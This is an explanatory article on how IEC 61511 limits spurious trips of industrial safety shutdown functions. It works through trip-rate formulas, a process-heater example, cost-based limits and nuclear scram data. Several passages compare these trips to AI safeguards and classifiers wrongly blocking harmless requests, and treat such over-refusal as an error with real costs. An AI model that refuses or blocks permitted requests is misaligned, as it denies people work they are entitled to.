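# Maximum Spurious Trip Rate as a Safety Requirement, from Industrial Shutdown Systems to AI Safeguards

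## What a spurious trip is and why a specification limits it

A spurious trip is the activation of a safety system when there is nothing for it to protect against. On an oil or gas installation, for example, a flame detector can mistake reflected sunlight for a fire, causing the control logic to close the valves that feed the plant and stop production. The example of reflected sunlight comes from *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of Norwegian University of Science and Technology lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand. The slides also include a slightly different case, in which the detector picks up a real flame from welding.

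The same error occurs wherever an automatic safeguard acts on imperfect information, such as when a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there or a language model refuses a harmless question. The process industries (chemicals, oil refining, gas, paper, power generation) are a good place to start because their main safety standard, IEC 61511, requires designers to write down how often each automatic shutdown function may trip by mistake.

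### The vocabulary of a shutdown

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020), a conference paper by a British safety consultant, describes a typical arrangement on the line to a process heater. Three transmitters measure the pressure. A logic solver, the unit that determines when to act, reads them and closes two valves to shut the line when the pressure reaches 48 bar. The transmitters, logic solver and valves together make up a safety instrumented function (SIF), and 48 bar is its trip point, the measured value at which it acts. The safe state is the condition the function brings the process to, which here is a line with no flow.

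A demand is a real condition in which the plant needs the function. Demands are rare. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* gives "less than once per year" as the boundary of low-demand operation. The safety requirements specification (SRS) sets out what each function must do, and how reliably, before anyone buys equipment.

The meaning of "spurious trip" varies. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguish three events that people often confuse. A spurious operation is a single element acting without cause, such as one of three transmitters giving a false high reading. A spurious trip is the whole function acting without cause. A spurious shutdown is a stop of all or part of the process without cause. One can happen without the next, since a single false reading need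 not trip a function that requires two high readings. Some industry documents use "spurious trip" for the single element acting and others for the plant stopping, so two published rates may count different events.

### What the standard requires

Clause 10.3.2 of IEC 61511-1, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, lists what the safety requirements specification (SRS) has to contain. One item is the "maximum allowable spurious trip rate for each SIF" (IEC, 2016), where SIF means safety instrumented function. The item gives no number or method.

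The requirement already appears in clause 10.3.1 of the 2003 text, which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009). The 2016 edition added the words "for each SIF", which tightened the requirement a little because a single figure for a whole safety system no longer suffices. It may also have loosened the requirement by adding "as applicable" to the sentence that opens the list. A designer could take that as permission to skip the item for a function whose false trips cost little and endanger nobody, though Ye treats it simply as an obligation. The foreword to IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the version that marks up the changes, does not list the item among the significant ones. The 2016 text, with a 2017 amendment, is still current in the series pack that IEC (2026) put on sale in February.

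The standard is much more exact about the opposite error. It sorts functions into four safety integrity levels, each with a numerical band for the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function does not act when needed. Level 2, for instance, requires an average PFD below 1 in 100, and its band extends down to 1 in 1,000. The standard sets no such bands for the spurious trip rate. As worded, the clause requires a company to state a limit but does not require that limit to be low.

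There is also no official way to calculate the rate. Ye notes that neither IEC 61511 nor IEC 61508, the parent standard for electronic safety systems across industries, gives a formula. Lundteigen and Rausand likewise remark that IEC 61511 calls for the rate to be estimated and considered but does not specify how. Engineers take their formulas from textbooks and handbooks instead. Ye was writing about the 2010 edition of IEC 61508; The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the next edition.

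### Two ways to be wrong, and a deliberate tilt

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) measures how likely a protection system is to fail to act when it should, and the spurious trip rate measures how often it acts when it should not. According to Ye, safety engineers are often preoccupied with PFD because it determines the integrity level, and many ignore the spurious trip rate.

The official terminology probably encourages this. IEC 61508 counts a fault that causes a spurious trip as a "safe failure", and the 2003 text of IEC 61511 gives "nuisance failure" and "spurious trip failure" as other names for a safe failure. The label is fair in that the fault has not stopped the safety function from reaching the safe state, but a spurious trip can create a hazard where there was none. Lundteigen and Rausand give the examples of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving and a valve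 that closes without cause on the outlet of a production separator, the vessel in which an oil installation separates what comes out of the well. OREDA, a reliability database for the oil and gas industry, classes spurious activations as critical failures because of the lost production.

Designers nevertheless make their systems more prone to false trips on purpose. For example, a shutdown valve may have a spring that pushes it closed and compressed air that holds it open, with an electric current keeping the air in. The logic solver trips the function by cutting the current, which lets the air escape and the spring shut the valve. A severed cable or a power cut has the same effect. If the valve instead needed current to close, a severed cable would change nothing visible, and the operators might learn of it only when a real demand came and the valve stayed open. The 2003 edition therefore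 requires any subsystem that does not go to the safe state when it loses power to have a backup supply and means of detecting both broken circuits and loss of power.

Fail-safe design turns some hidden, dangerous faults into immediate, obvious stops. This is usually worthwhile, but it also causes false trips, which *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* calls a side effect of the design. Some systems also trip whenever their own diagnostics find a dangerous fault, and for those systems Ye's method adds the detected faults to the trip rate. Redundancy can raise the rate too, since two valves that can each stop the flow can also each stop it by mistake. Requiring several channels to agree before a trip removes much of this increase.

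### Broken parts and tight trip points

Many false trips begin with a component failure, such as a transmitter sticking at a high reading, a valve closing by itself, or the site losing electricity or instrument air. Engineers can look up the rates of these failures in databases, and Ye's calculation uses those rates.

A trip point set too close to normal operation causes false trips even when all the equipment is working. Suppose a vessel normally runs at up to 45 bar and becomes dangerous at 60. The trip point has to lie between the two, far enough below 60 to allow for measurement error and the time the valves take to close. Ordinary pressure swings never reach a trip point of 55 bar, but with one at 46 bar, a disturbance that would have died away in a minute stops the plant.

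Whether such a stop counts as spurious depends on the definition of a demand. In Ye's heater example, the demand is the pressure reaching 48 bar. Under that definition, any true crossing of the trip point is a demand, so the trip is always correct and no trip point can be too strict. If a demand is instead a condition in which the plant needed protection, a trip on a harmless swing is spurious. The second definition is better for comparing safeguards because it counts trips caused by an overly strict trip point as spurious.

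The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better components and voting reduce trips from failed parts, but they do little about a pressure swing that all three transmitters see at once, or a reflection that falls on every detector facing the same way. Lundteigen and Rausand count such false demands as a separate term in the trip rate and multiply them by the probability that the function works, so a more dependable function trips on more of them. To remove these trips, a designer has to move the trip point, find a sensor that can tell sunlight from fire, or run the process more steadily. Software safeguards, including AI classifiers, have few parts that wear out, so most of their false positives come from false demands.

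### Three reasons for a limit

Ye gives three reasons for considering the spurious trip rate during design. A needless shutdown means lost production. It also forces people to investigate and restart the process, which creates more chances for human error. Finally, frequent false trips undermine operators' trust, so they may bypass the function (disable it temporarily or permanently). Lundteigen and Rausand's slides give a similar list and add that stopping and starting puts excessive stress on equipment. Their 2008 article also names hazards during restoration.

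These claims need different amounts of proof. The claim that a stopped plant loses money needs little evidence beyond a figure for the loss. Lost money alone would justify a line in the business case, but it would not explain why the limit appears in a *safety* requirements specification, next to the integrity levels. At least one of the other claims has to be true to explain that.

Start-up is risky, but the restart argument also requires evidence that needless stops add enough risk to weigh against the accidents that a more sensitive system prevents. The balance may vary a good deal between a gas compressor that restarts in minutes and a unit that takes days and dozens of manual steps to restart.

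The argument from trust assumes that false trips lower trust and that lower trust leads people to switch protection off. Either assumption could be wrong. People also bypass functions for reasons unrelated to trust, such as testing a sensor while the plant runs. The standard allows for this, and its 2016 list calls for written procedures to control each bypass and clear it afterwards. The list also covers resetting and restarting, but nothing in the clause connects these items or the bypass procedures to the trip rate. Ye and the lecture slides list the reasons for limiting spurious trips as common knowledge among practitioners, without accident data. Those reasons may well be right, but the evidence for them has to come from other sources.

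### Three measures of false alarm

People describe how often a safeguard errs in at least three ways, and a good deal of confusion comes from moving between them unannounced.

The spurious trip rate, which IEC 61511 limits, is the number of false trips per unit of time. At a steady rate of 0.1 per year, a function should produce about two false trips in twenty years.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the safeguard blocks. It suits systems that evaluate cases separately, such as a classifier that checks each request to an AI model. The trip rate also depends on traffic, so if the number of harmless requests doubles and the false positive rate stays the same, the number of false blocks doubles too.

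The false alarm share is the proportion of all alarms, or of all blocks, that are false. It depends heavily on how common real danger is, which the safeguard's designer does not control.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A classifier blocks 0.1% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones, and it handles 100,000 requests a day on each of two services. The general service receives 10 harmful requests a day, and the other, which attracts abuse, receives 10,000.

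| | General service | Service that attracts abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked per day | 9 | 9,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked per day | about 100 | 90 |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of all blocks that are false | about 92% | about 1% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. It allows 99.9% of harmless requests, but on the general service more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are harmless.

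Industrial shutdown functions resemble the general service because real demands on them are rare. Suppose a function trips falsely once in ten years and meets a real demand once in fifty. Most plants would accept that false trip rate, yet over fifty years the staff can expect about five false trips and one real one. Limiting the rate is the natural way to reduce lost production, since every stop costs money whatever share of stops is false. It is less clear whether the limit also protects trust. If operators judge a function by how often its trips have been justified, they can distrust it even when the plant stays well within its limit.

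## A pressure trip on a process heater, worked through in numbers

A company that sets a limit on spurious trips has to predict their rate before building anything, because counting real ones would take decades. The prediction starts from each component's failure rate and how many components have to trip before the whole function does. Ye's heater function is small enough that its spurious trip rate can be calculated by hand.

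The function protects a line in which one section can withstand 139 bar and another only 48. At least two of the three transmitters must read 48 bar or more before the logic solver acts. Engineers write this as 2oo3, for "two out of three". In general, MooN means that M of the N channels must signal a trip. The single logic solver is 1oo1. The two shutdown valves are in series, so either can stop the flow alone, which makes them 1oo2.

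### One pipe, two diagrams

Engineers analyse such arrangements with a reliability block diagram, a drawing in which the system works if an unbroken path connects its two ends. When the job is to stop the flow, the two valves are parallel paths, because if one sticks open, the other can still close.

When the aim is to avoid false stops, the two valves act in series, because a false closure of either one stops the flow. The second valve therefore makes the line safer in an emergency but doubles the number of false closures.

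The same reasoning applies to any MooN arrangement, where M of the N channels are enough to trip the function, whether in an emergency or by mistake. The plant keeps running as long as no more than M − 1 channels err, so at least N − M + 1 must behave correctly. An arrangement that is MooN for acting on a demand is therefore (N−M+1)ooN for avoiding a spurious trip. 1oo2 becomes 2oo2, 2oo2 becomes 1oo2, and 2oo3 stays 2oo3.

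Lundteigen and Rausand describe this in terms of fault tolerance. A MooN group can lose N − M channels to dangerous faults and still act on a demand, and M − 1 channels can give false signals without stopping the plant. These two numbers add up to N − 1. With four channels, 1oo4 tolerates three dangerous faults and no false signals, while 3oo4 tolerates one dangerous fault and two false signals. Changing the vote increases one tolerance by reducing the other, so a designer who wants more of both has to add channels.

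### The formulas

The spurious trip rate (STR) of a group of identical channels depends on three quantities:

- λ is the rate at which one channel gives a false trip signal or acts falsely, per hour.
- β is the share of those failures that come from a common cause and affect all the channels at once.
- MDT is the mean down time, the average number of hours from a failure until someone has repaired it.

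| Arrangement | Spurious trip rate per hour |
|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λ |
| 1oo2 | 2λ |
| 2oo2 | 2(1 − β)²λ²·MDT + βλ |
| 2oo3 | 6(1 − β)²λ²·MDT + βλ |

Lundteigen and Rausand derive the 2oo3 formula in their lecture slides. Any of the three transmitters may fail first, at a combined rate of 3(1 − β)λ. This trips the function only if one of the other two also fails before the repair is complete, which has a probability of about 2(1 − β)λ·MDT. Multiplying the two expressions gives the term that begins with 6. The rate of common cause failures, βλ, is then added because each of them trips the function immediately.

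Ye's general formula for M ≥ 2 is M·C(N,M)·[(1 − β)λ]^M·MDT^(M−1) + βλ, where C(N,M) is the number of ways to choose M channels from N. The rate for the whole function is the sum of the transmitter, solver and valve rates.

Vatn's Norwegian lecture notes, *TPK4120* (2022), list maintenance errors, design faults and excessive stress among the common causes that can make several channels fail together. If a technician miscalibrates all three transmitters on the same morning, voting gives no protection against the error. When two channels must agree to cause a trip, these shared failures usually determine the spurious trip rate, because two independent failures within about a day of each other are extremely rare. The same limit applies to AI safeguards that block a request only when a second classifier confirms the first, since two classifiers with similar blind spots will make many of the same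 mistakes.

### Three ways to arrange the valves

These values are illustrative. A transmitter fails spuriously at a rate of 2 per million hours, the logic solver at 1 and a valve at 3. β is 5%, and a repair takes 24 hours. The company will accept one false trip in 20 years, or about 5.7 per million hours.

For the transmitters, the independent term is 6 × 0.95² × (2 × 10⁻⁶)² × 24, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The common cause term is 0.05 × 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is nearly 200 times as large. The table gives all rates per million hours.

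| Valves | Transmitters | Solver | Valves' share | Total | One false trip in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, either stops the flow (1oo2) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 7.10 | 16 years |
| One (1oo1) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.10 | 28 years |
| Two, both must close (2oo2) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.25 | 91 years |

Ye's arrangement, with 1oo2 valves, exceeds the limit on spurious trips. The valves cause about 85% of its spurious trips and the transmitters less than 2%, so adding a fourth transmitter would waste money.

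For the 2oo2 arrangement, the designer has to split the line into two parallel branches with a valve on each, so that a false closure of one valve reduces the flow without stopping it. Two valves in a single pipe cannot be 2oo2, because closing either one stops the flow.

*Solutions for problems* (Rausand and Lundteigen, 2017), the answers to the exercises in their textbook, works through a similar function with 2oo4 transmitters and 1oo2 valves. The valves are assumed to be less reliable, each closing falsely 10 times per million hours, and the total is 26.8 false trips per million hours, or about one every four years. The valves again contribute three-quarters of the total.

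These are long-run averages, and the number of trips in any given period varies by chance. If trips arrive independently at a constant rate, as is usually assumed, the 1oo2 design has a 29% chance of running for 20 years without a false trip, even though it misses the limit. A design that exactly meets the limit has a 63% chance of at least one false trip in that time. A company therefore cannot tell from a single function's record whether it complies, and has to rely on the calculation or pool the records of many similar functions.

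The calculation also assumes that somebody notices a single false reading. Ye considers this reasonable because diagnostics, inspections or the trip itself reveal most spurious failures. If a transmitter could read high unnoticed until a yearly test, the independent term for the transmitters would rise from about 0.0005 to 0.09 per million hours, nearly matching the common cause term. An inexpensive alarm that reports any disagreement between the three readings prevents this.

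### What the valves give up on a real demand

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) depends on dangerous undetected failures, such as a valve that has seized open without anyone knowing. These failures occur at a rate λ_DU, and tests at intervals of τ reveal them. Vatn derives the PFD of a single valve by averaging the probability that it has failed over the time between tests. This probability rises from zero just after a test to about λ_DU·τ by the next one, so the average is about λ_DU·τ/2. If closing either of two valves is enough, the function fails only when both valves have failed. The average of the squared probability is then (λ_DU·τ)²/3, to which Vatn adds a common cause term. If both valves must close, one seized valve defeats the function.

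For an illustrative λ_DU of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly tests (8,760 hours) and the same β of 5%, the results for the valves alone are:

| Valves | Formula | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | [(1 − β)λ_DU·τ]²/3 + βλ_DU·τ/2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1oo1 | λ_DU·τ/2 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 2oo2 | λ_DU·τ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |

*SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) sets out the standard's own formulas, which also include faults that the diagnostics detect and the time to repair them. These formulas give almost the same figures when there are no detected faults and repairs are short.

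The 2oo2 pair has the lowest false trip rate, but it is about 36 times as likely as the 1oo2 pair to fail when needed. If the function must reach safety integrity level 3, which requires a PFD below 1 in 1,000, only the 1oo2 valves qualify. At level 2, the 2oo2 valves would use 88% of the permitted 1 in 100, before counting the transmitters and the solver. Rausand and Lundteigen reject 2oo2 valves in their own exercise because the change would most likely violate the integrity requirement.

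Suppose a real demand comes once in ten years. Moving from 1oo2 to 2oo2 prevents about five false trips per century, but the valves then fail to stop a demand about once in 1,100 years instead of once in 41,000. The plant avoids about 60 false trips for each additional unprotected demand, so the change is a bad one if a burst line does more harm than 60 needless stops.

Four valves avoid most of this conflict. If they are arranged in two parallel branches, with two valves in series on each, one valve can close falsely without stopping the flow, and one can stick open without preventing a shutdown. With the same values, false stops from the valves fall to about 0.15 per million hours, and the PFD is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. But Rausand and Lundteigen rule out such arrangements for valves because of cost, complexity and sometimes weight.

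### Where the limit comes from

The usual commercial method compares the cost of a trip with the cost of preventing it. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, part of the handbook for a plant-management program, gives the example of a pressure sensor whose false trips each stop production for four hours, at a cost of $100,000 an hour. If a single sensor trips falsely once in 100 years, it costs $4,000 a year on average. The program calculates how much of this a second sensor would save, accounts for ten-year depreciation and the extra testing and repair, and recommends the purchase if the return on capital exceeds 15%.

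The handbook multiplies a β of 0.04 by a rate of 0.01 a year and gets 0.004, but the correct answer is 0.0004. The second sensor therefore saves $3,840 a year, not the $2,400 that the handbook gives.

The same method applies to the heater. If each trip costs $400,000, replacing the 1oo2 valves with the four-valve arrangement saves about $20,500 a year. If the purchase must return 15% a year on the full investment after ten-year depreciation, the company can justify spending about $82,000 on the extra valves and pipework, less an allowance for testing and repair. If each trip costs only $40,000, that limit drops to about $8,200, and the company would probably accept the false trips.

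A company can also set the limit from a budget. If it accepts an average loss of $20,000 a year from this function and each trip costs $400,000, the limit is 0.05 trips a year, or one every 20 years.

Cenosco notes that safety considerations rarely enter its calculation, because a spurious trip puts the process into a safe state. That reasoning fails when the stop itself is dangerous, and the limit should then come from the risk. Suppose one false trip in 500 leads to a serious release, and the company tolerates one such release in 10,000 years. The function may then trip falsely at most once in 20 years, whatever a trip costs in lost production. The probability of 1 in 500 is invented, and a real one is hard to obtain.

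Some companies prefer fixed grades to separate calculations. Risknowlogy's *The Spurious Trip Level™ Concept For Safety Functions* describes a commercial scheme of five levels, each ten times as strict as the one below. Costlier trips call for higher levels. The scheme is modeled on safety integrity levels, but someone still has to estimate the cost of a trip to choose the level.

A thesis by Torres Echeverria and the later *Multi-objective optimization of safety instrumented systems maintenance strategy* (2021) search for designs or maintenance plans that keep PFD, spurious trip rate and lifetime cost low at the same time. Usually no single design is best on all three, so the company still has to decide how many false trips it will accept for a given gain in safety.

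### Other ways to lower the rate

For the heater, better valves are probably the best remedy. If each valve closed falsely 2.3 times per million hours instead of 3, the 1oo2 arrangement would just meet the limit with its PFD unchanged. The main drawback is the price, provided the new valves are no more likely to seize.

Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the safe failure fraction can be a misleading guide to choosing a valve. This fraction, which the integrity requirements take into account, is the share of a component's failures that are safe or that its diagnostics detect, so a component can improve it by failing safely more often. A valve with one dangerous undetected failure and three safe ones per million hours has a safe failure fraction of 75%. Another, with one dangerous undetected failure and nine safe ones, has a fraction of 90%, although it is no safer and closes falsely three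 times as often. They therefore recommend looking for low rates of both kinds of failure.

Diagnostics can reduce false trips or add to them, depending on what the logic solver does when it finds a fault. In Rausand and Lundteigen's exercise, the solver contributes 6.1 trips per million hours, and 6.0 of those happen because it detects a dangerous fault in itself. The solver could instead raise an alarm and let the process keep running during the repair, with reduced protection. Operators then need temporary measures to compensate, Ed Marszal, president of the American safety consultancy Kenexis, explains in a podcast on IEC 61511. He says almost everyone assumes a repair time of 72 hours. With that repair time, a single component with two detected dangerous faults per million hours adds about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ to the PFD if the process keeps running during repairs. If the process trips on each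 fault instead, the component adds one false trip every 57 years.

Marszal also describes a compromise between the two. In a refinery's sulphur recovery unit, operators may add pure oxygen to the air to increase throughput, but too much oxygen can set the catalyst on fire. If the temperature sensor that guards against this fails, stopping the unit may force the whole refinery to cut back. The safety system can instead shut off only the pure oxygen and let the unit keep running on air, which lowers output a little and removes much of the danger.

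More frequent testing does not change the spurious trip rate, as Rausand and Lundteigen note, but it can make a less trip-prone design acceptable. A single valve already meets the heater's spurious trip limit. To match the PFD of the 1oo2 pair, it would need a full test about every three weeks, and each full test closes the line. Operators can test the valve without stopping the process by moving it only part of the way. In another of Rausand and Lundteigen's exercises, regular partial tests reduce a valve's PFD by 44%, which is useful but far less than the eighteenfold reduction the single valve needs.

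Filtering and time delays reduce false trips from brief disturbances. A filter averages recent readings, and a delay requires the high pressure to last for some seconds before the function trips. Both delay the response to a real demand. If the pressure rises by half a bar per second, a four-second delay lets it climb another two bar, and the weaker section of Ye's line, which can withstand only 48 bar, would be exposed to 50. The designer could compensate by tripping at 46 bar, but that is closer to normal operating pressure and would bring back some of the false trips.

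Raising the trip point uses up the same reserve. Neither a delay nor a higher trip point changes the calculated PFD, which covers only failed components. A function can therefore keep its calculated integrity level and still react too late to some real demands. Similarly, the spurious trip formula does not count the trips from harmless pressure swings that these measures prevent.

For a few functions, designers reverse the usual fail-safe principle. A hydrocracker, a refinery unit that breaks down heavy oil with hydrogen under high pressure, has a valve that vents the reactor if the reaction runs away. Opening it unnecessarily can damage the reactor and send a huge amount of flammable gas to the flare. In another episode of the podcast, Kenexis's Marszal says that designers therefore often use a valve that needs air pressure to open. A loss of air then disables the valve instead of venting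 the reactor by mistake.

### Which formula is right

Engineers do not agree on the formulas. Lundteigen and Rausand's slides compare three for 1oo2 valves. Their textbook gives (2 − β)λ, the Norwegian PDS method gives 2λ, and a technical report by the International Society of Automation (ISA) gives (2 + β)λ. A common cause that closes both valves produces one trip, but it is included in each valve's failure rate, so 2λ counts it twice. The textbook formula removes the duplicate, while ISA's counts the common cause a third time. Leaving detected faults aside, the formulas give one false trip of the heater in 16.4, 16.1 and 15.7 years respectively, so the design fails the limit under all three.

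The PDS method also models common causes differently. The ordinary β model assumes that a common cause always affects every channel, but in practice it may affect only two of the three transmitters. Two are enough to trip a 2oo3 group, so PDS multiplies its common cause term by 2.0. With 2oo2 valves, this raises the heater's calculated false trip rate from one in 91 years to one in 85.

Ye reports an outright error in the same ISA report. The rule for spurious trips requires converting 2oo4 to 3oo4, but the report's formula for 2oo4 skips this step. It therefore calculates how often three channels fail together, when two are enough to stop the plant. Ye adds that Saudi Aramco took its formulas from the ISA report, so such mistakes can spread from one company's procedures to another's. The error has little effect on the result as long as common causes dominate. With the transmitter values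 used here, the whole independent term for 2oo4 is about 1% of the group's total.

The treatment of detected dangerous faults makes a larger difference. For systems that trip on such faults, Ye adds the fault rate to each channel's rate, so one faulty valve out of two stops the plant. Lundteigen and Rausand's formula counts a trip only when too many channels are faulty for the function to act. If each heater valve had two detected dangerous faults per million hours, Ye's method would give one false trip in 10 years and Lundteigen and Rausand's one in 16. Each may be right for a different plant, because the logic solver can be programmed either way.

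Lundteigen and Rausand proposed a new set of formulas in a 2008 article. In 2016, Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen reported in *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* that the available formulas still had weaknesses. They developed another set by analysing more closely how failures are classified and how they spread through a system. That focus seems right, since most of the disagreement is about which events to count.

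The input data probably matter more than any of this. *Spurious activations of safety-instrumented systems* (2015), a Norwegian master's thesis that compares the formulas, finds that β contributes most and proposes a way to determine it. IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating β for dangerous failures, but Lundteigen and Rausand doubt that it suits spurious ones. For example, corrosion can make a valve stick open, while a hydraulic fluid leak can make it close. Doubling β to 10% shortens the interval for the 2oo2 design from 91 years to 76. An error in the valves' failure rate has more effect on the 1oo2 design, which trips once in 9 years instead of 16 if the valves close falsely twice as often as the designer assumed.

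### Is a number for every function worth the trouble?

Marszal thinks it usually is not. He calls the requirement "busy work" for plants where a false trip presents no hazard and little nuisance, and recommends writing the maximum allowable rate as infinity. His example is a batch plant that can restart in five minutes. A Kenexis article on nuisance trips adds that one cannot tell from a limit such as once in ten years for each function how often the whole plant will stop, or how much a stop will matter.

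The article proposes a simpler rule. If an instrument's failure would shut down the plant at a cost above, say, $500,000, the design has to tolerate one such failure. Otherwise the instrument needs no extra protection against false trips. The rule requires no failure data and little consulting time, and Kenexis maintains that it produces better designs. But it ignores how often instruments fail, so one that causes a $400,000 shutdown every two years gets no backup, while one that causes a $600,000 shutdown every thousand years does.

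The objection about the whole plant is correct, but the separate figures are useful for estimating the plant's total and setting a limit for each function. A plant with 40 functions, each tripping falsely once in 20 years and each able to stop production, will have about two false stops a year. If the company wants no more than one in five years, each function has to average no more than one false trip in 200 years. Rausand and Lundteigen make the same point about their exercise: the trip rate may look acceptable for one system, but five such systems would need an intervention almost every year. The designer can also use the calculation for each function to find which part to improve, as with the heater's valves.

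Marszal's strongest argument concerns valves that several functions share. Suppose five functions each have their own single transmitter but use the heater's solver and 1oo2 valves. With the earlier failure rates, each function alone trips falsely once in about 13 years, but the valves close falsely once in about 7 years because a failure of any of the five transmitters can close them. Adding the five functions' rates overstates the trip rate, at once in two and a half years, because it counts the same solver and valves five times.

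This is a reason to put the limit on the valve, as Marszal recommends where a false activation creates a new hazard. He would then calculate how often everything connected to the valve can activate it, and design the redundancy and testing to keep that rate tolerable. For other plants he accepts a general limit of one false trip in five or ten years, written once for the whole system, on the grounds that startup and shutdown are the most dangerous modes of operation.

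## Reactor scrams and the hazards of stopping and restarting

Marszal's claim that startup and shutdown are the most dangerous modes of operation is hard to check in refineries and chemical plants, because companies seldom publish records of their trips. It is easier to check in nuclear power, because US plants report each scram, the rapid shutdown of a reactor, to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and analysts have estimated how likely various kinds of scram are to end in core damage.

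### What a scram does to the plant

A scram drives control rods into the reactor core and stops the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. This heat is 6 or 7% of full power immediately afterwards and more than 1% an hour later. In a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, that is roughly 200 megawatts at first and about 40 after an hour, which is enough to melt the fuel if nothing carries the heat away.

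In a pressurized-water reactor, the commoner American type, the heat normally boils water in steam generators, and the steam drives a turbine. The turbine stops with the reactor, so the plant has to rearrange itself within a minute or so:

1. Bypass valves open and send the steam around the turbine, straight to the condenser that turns it back into water.
2. The main feedwater valves close part of the way, because the steam generators now need much less water.
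3. The plant's own generator no longer powers its pumps, so they switch to electricity from the grid.
4. Standby feedwater pumps start if the water level in the steam generators falls too low.

The NRC's *Changes to the Unplanned Scram and Unplanned Scram with Loss of Normal* (2000) describes the circuit through the condenser, feedwater system and steam generators as the normal heat removal path. A plant can lose this path in four ways: all main feedwater stops, the condenser loses its vacuum, isolation valves close in every main steam line, or the bypass valves fail to hold the reactor at the right pressure and temperature. The core is still safe then, because the plant can vent steam elsewhere and feed the steam generators with standby pumps, but those pumps may have stood idle for weeks. A failed standby pump has no effect while the reactor is running normally, but it can matter after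 a scram if the normal path is also lost.

A trip at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024 went partly wrong in this way. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, reports that a main transformer failed and caught fire, which tripped the reactor automatically. The fire also damaged the transformer that should have supplied half of the plant's equipment from the grid, and an emergency diesel generator had to power one of the safety-related circuits. The feedwater valves had switched to manual control, which blocks their automatic response to a trip, so they kept letting in too much water. The reactor coolant's temperature and pressure fell, and the low pressure triggered the signal for emergency injection. Operators reduced the feedwater by hand, and the pressure recovered before the emergency pumps injected anything.

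The Waterford trip was justified. A false trip would have required the same valves, pumps and electrical switches to work, but without a transformer fire disabling some of them.

### Why risk analyses begin with a scram

Risk analysts call the start of an accident sequence an initiating event. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) defines it as an unplanned event that forces a plant to shut down while its reactor is critical, meaning that the chain reaction is sustaining itself. Analysts then draw a tree of what could follow, with a branch wherever a system could work or fail. Some paths end in core damage, and their probabilities add up to the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event leads to a damaged core. Multiplying this by the event's frequency gives the event's contribution to the plant's yearly risk.

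A spurious trip enters the event tree at the same place as a justified one. Johnson and Ma classify spurious reactor trips as general transients, along with turbine trips and partial losses of feedwater. IEC 61508 would class the fault that causes such a trip as a safe failure, but nuclear risk analysts treat the trip itself as a possible start of an accident.

### The scram indicator

The NRC multiplies the number of unplanned scrams at a plant over the last four quarters by 7,000 and divides by the hours the reactor was critical. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that 7,000 hours is about a year of operation at 80% of capacity. The resulting rate puts the plant in one of four bands, and a worse band brings closer oversight.

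| Scrams per 7,000 critical hours | Band | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 or fewer | Green | About 95% of plants fell in this band |
| More than 3.0 | White | Outside the normal range for the industry |
| More than 6.0 | Yellow | Core damage frequency up by 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| More than 25.0 | Red | Core damage frequency up by 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |

The NRC found the two upper thresholds, 6 and 25 scrams, by raising the scram rate in risk models of a sample of plants. Between those thresholds, the added risk grows by 9 in 100,000, or about 5 in a million for each extra scram. This estimate is rough because it assumes that risk rises in a straight line with the number of scrams and that the sample can be treated as one typical plant, and neither assumption is quite true.

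The indicator counts both manual and automatic scrams, and it gives justified scrams the same weight as spurious ones. It is therefore not a spurious trip rate, although a plant with many spurious trips will score badly.

US reactors had 92 scrams in 2000, or about 0.9 per reactor. The yearly average since 2020 has been roughly half that of 2000 to 2004, with a slight rise toward the end of the series in 2024, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper by NRC staff for the agency's commissioners. Reactor closures explain little of the decline. Johnson and Ma list 46, 42 and 41 initiating events for 2020, 2021 and 2022, though the number of trips may be a little lower because one trip can appear under two headings. With just over 90 reactors operating, that is somewhat less than one trip per reactor every two years.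 These totals do not separate spurious trips from the rest, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from eliminating spurious trips.

### What halving the scrams is worth

Hunter gives the Waterford trip a conditional core damage probability of 6 in a million, close to the figure that the NRC's thresholds imply. If every scram were as dangerous as that one, the sums for a reactor at the 2000 rate and at half that rate would be:

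- 0.9 scrams a year × 6 × 10⁻⁶ = 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ core damage events a year
- 0.45 scrams a year × 6 × 10⁻⁶ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ core damage events a year

Halving the number of scrams halves this part of the risk, which lowers each reactor's core damage frequency by 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Across 94 reactors, that prevents about one case of core damage every 4,000 years. The NRC may allow a plant to make a permanent change that raises its core damage frequency by a similar amount, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ a year, under certain conditions and after a staff review.

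Even this is probably too generous, because Waterford's trip was complicated. Since 1988 the NRC has excluded plain trips, those with no loss of safety equipment, from its list of accident precursors because their risk is usually low. Most trips seem fairly plain. Of the 129 events that Johnson and Ma list for 2020 to 2022, 108 are general transients, which had no direct effect on the systems that remove decay heat.

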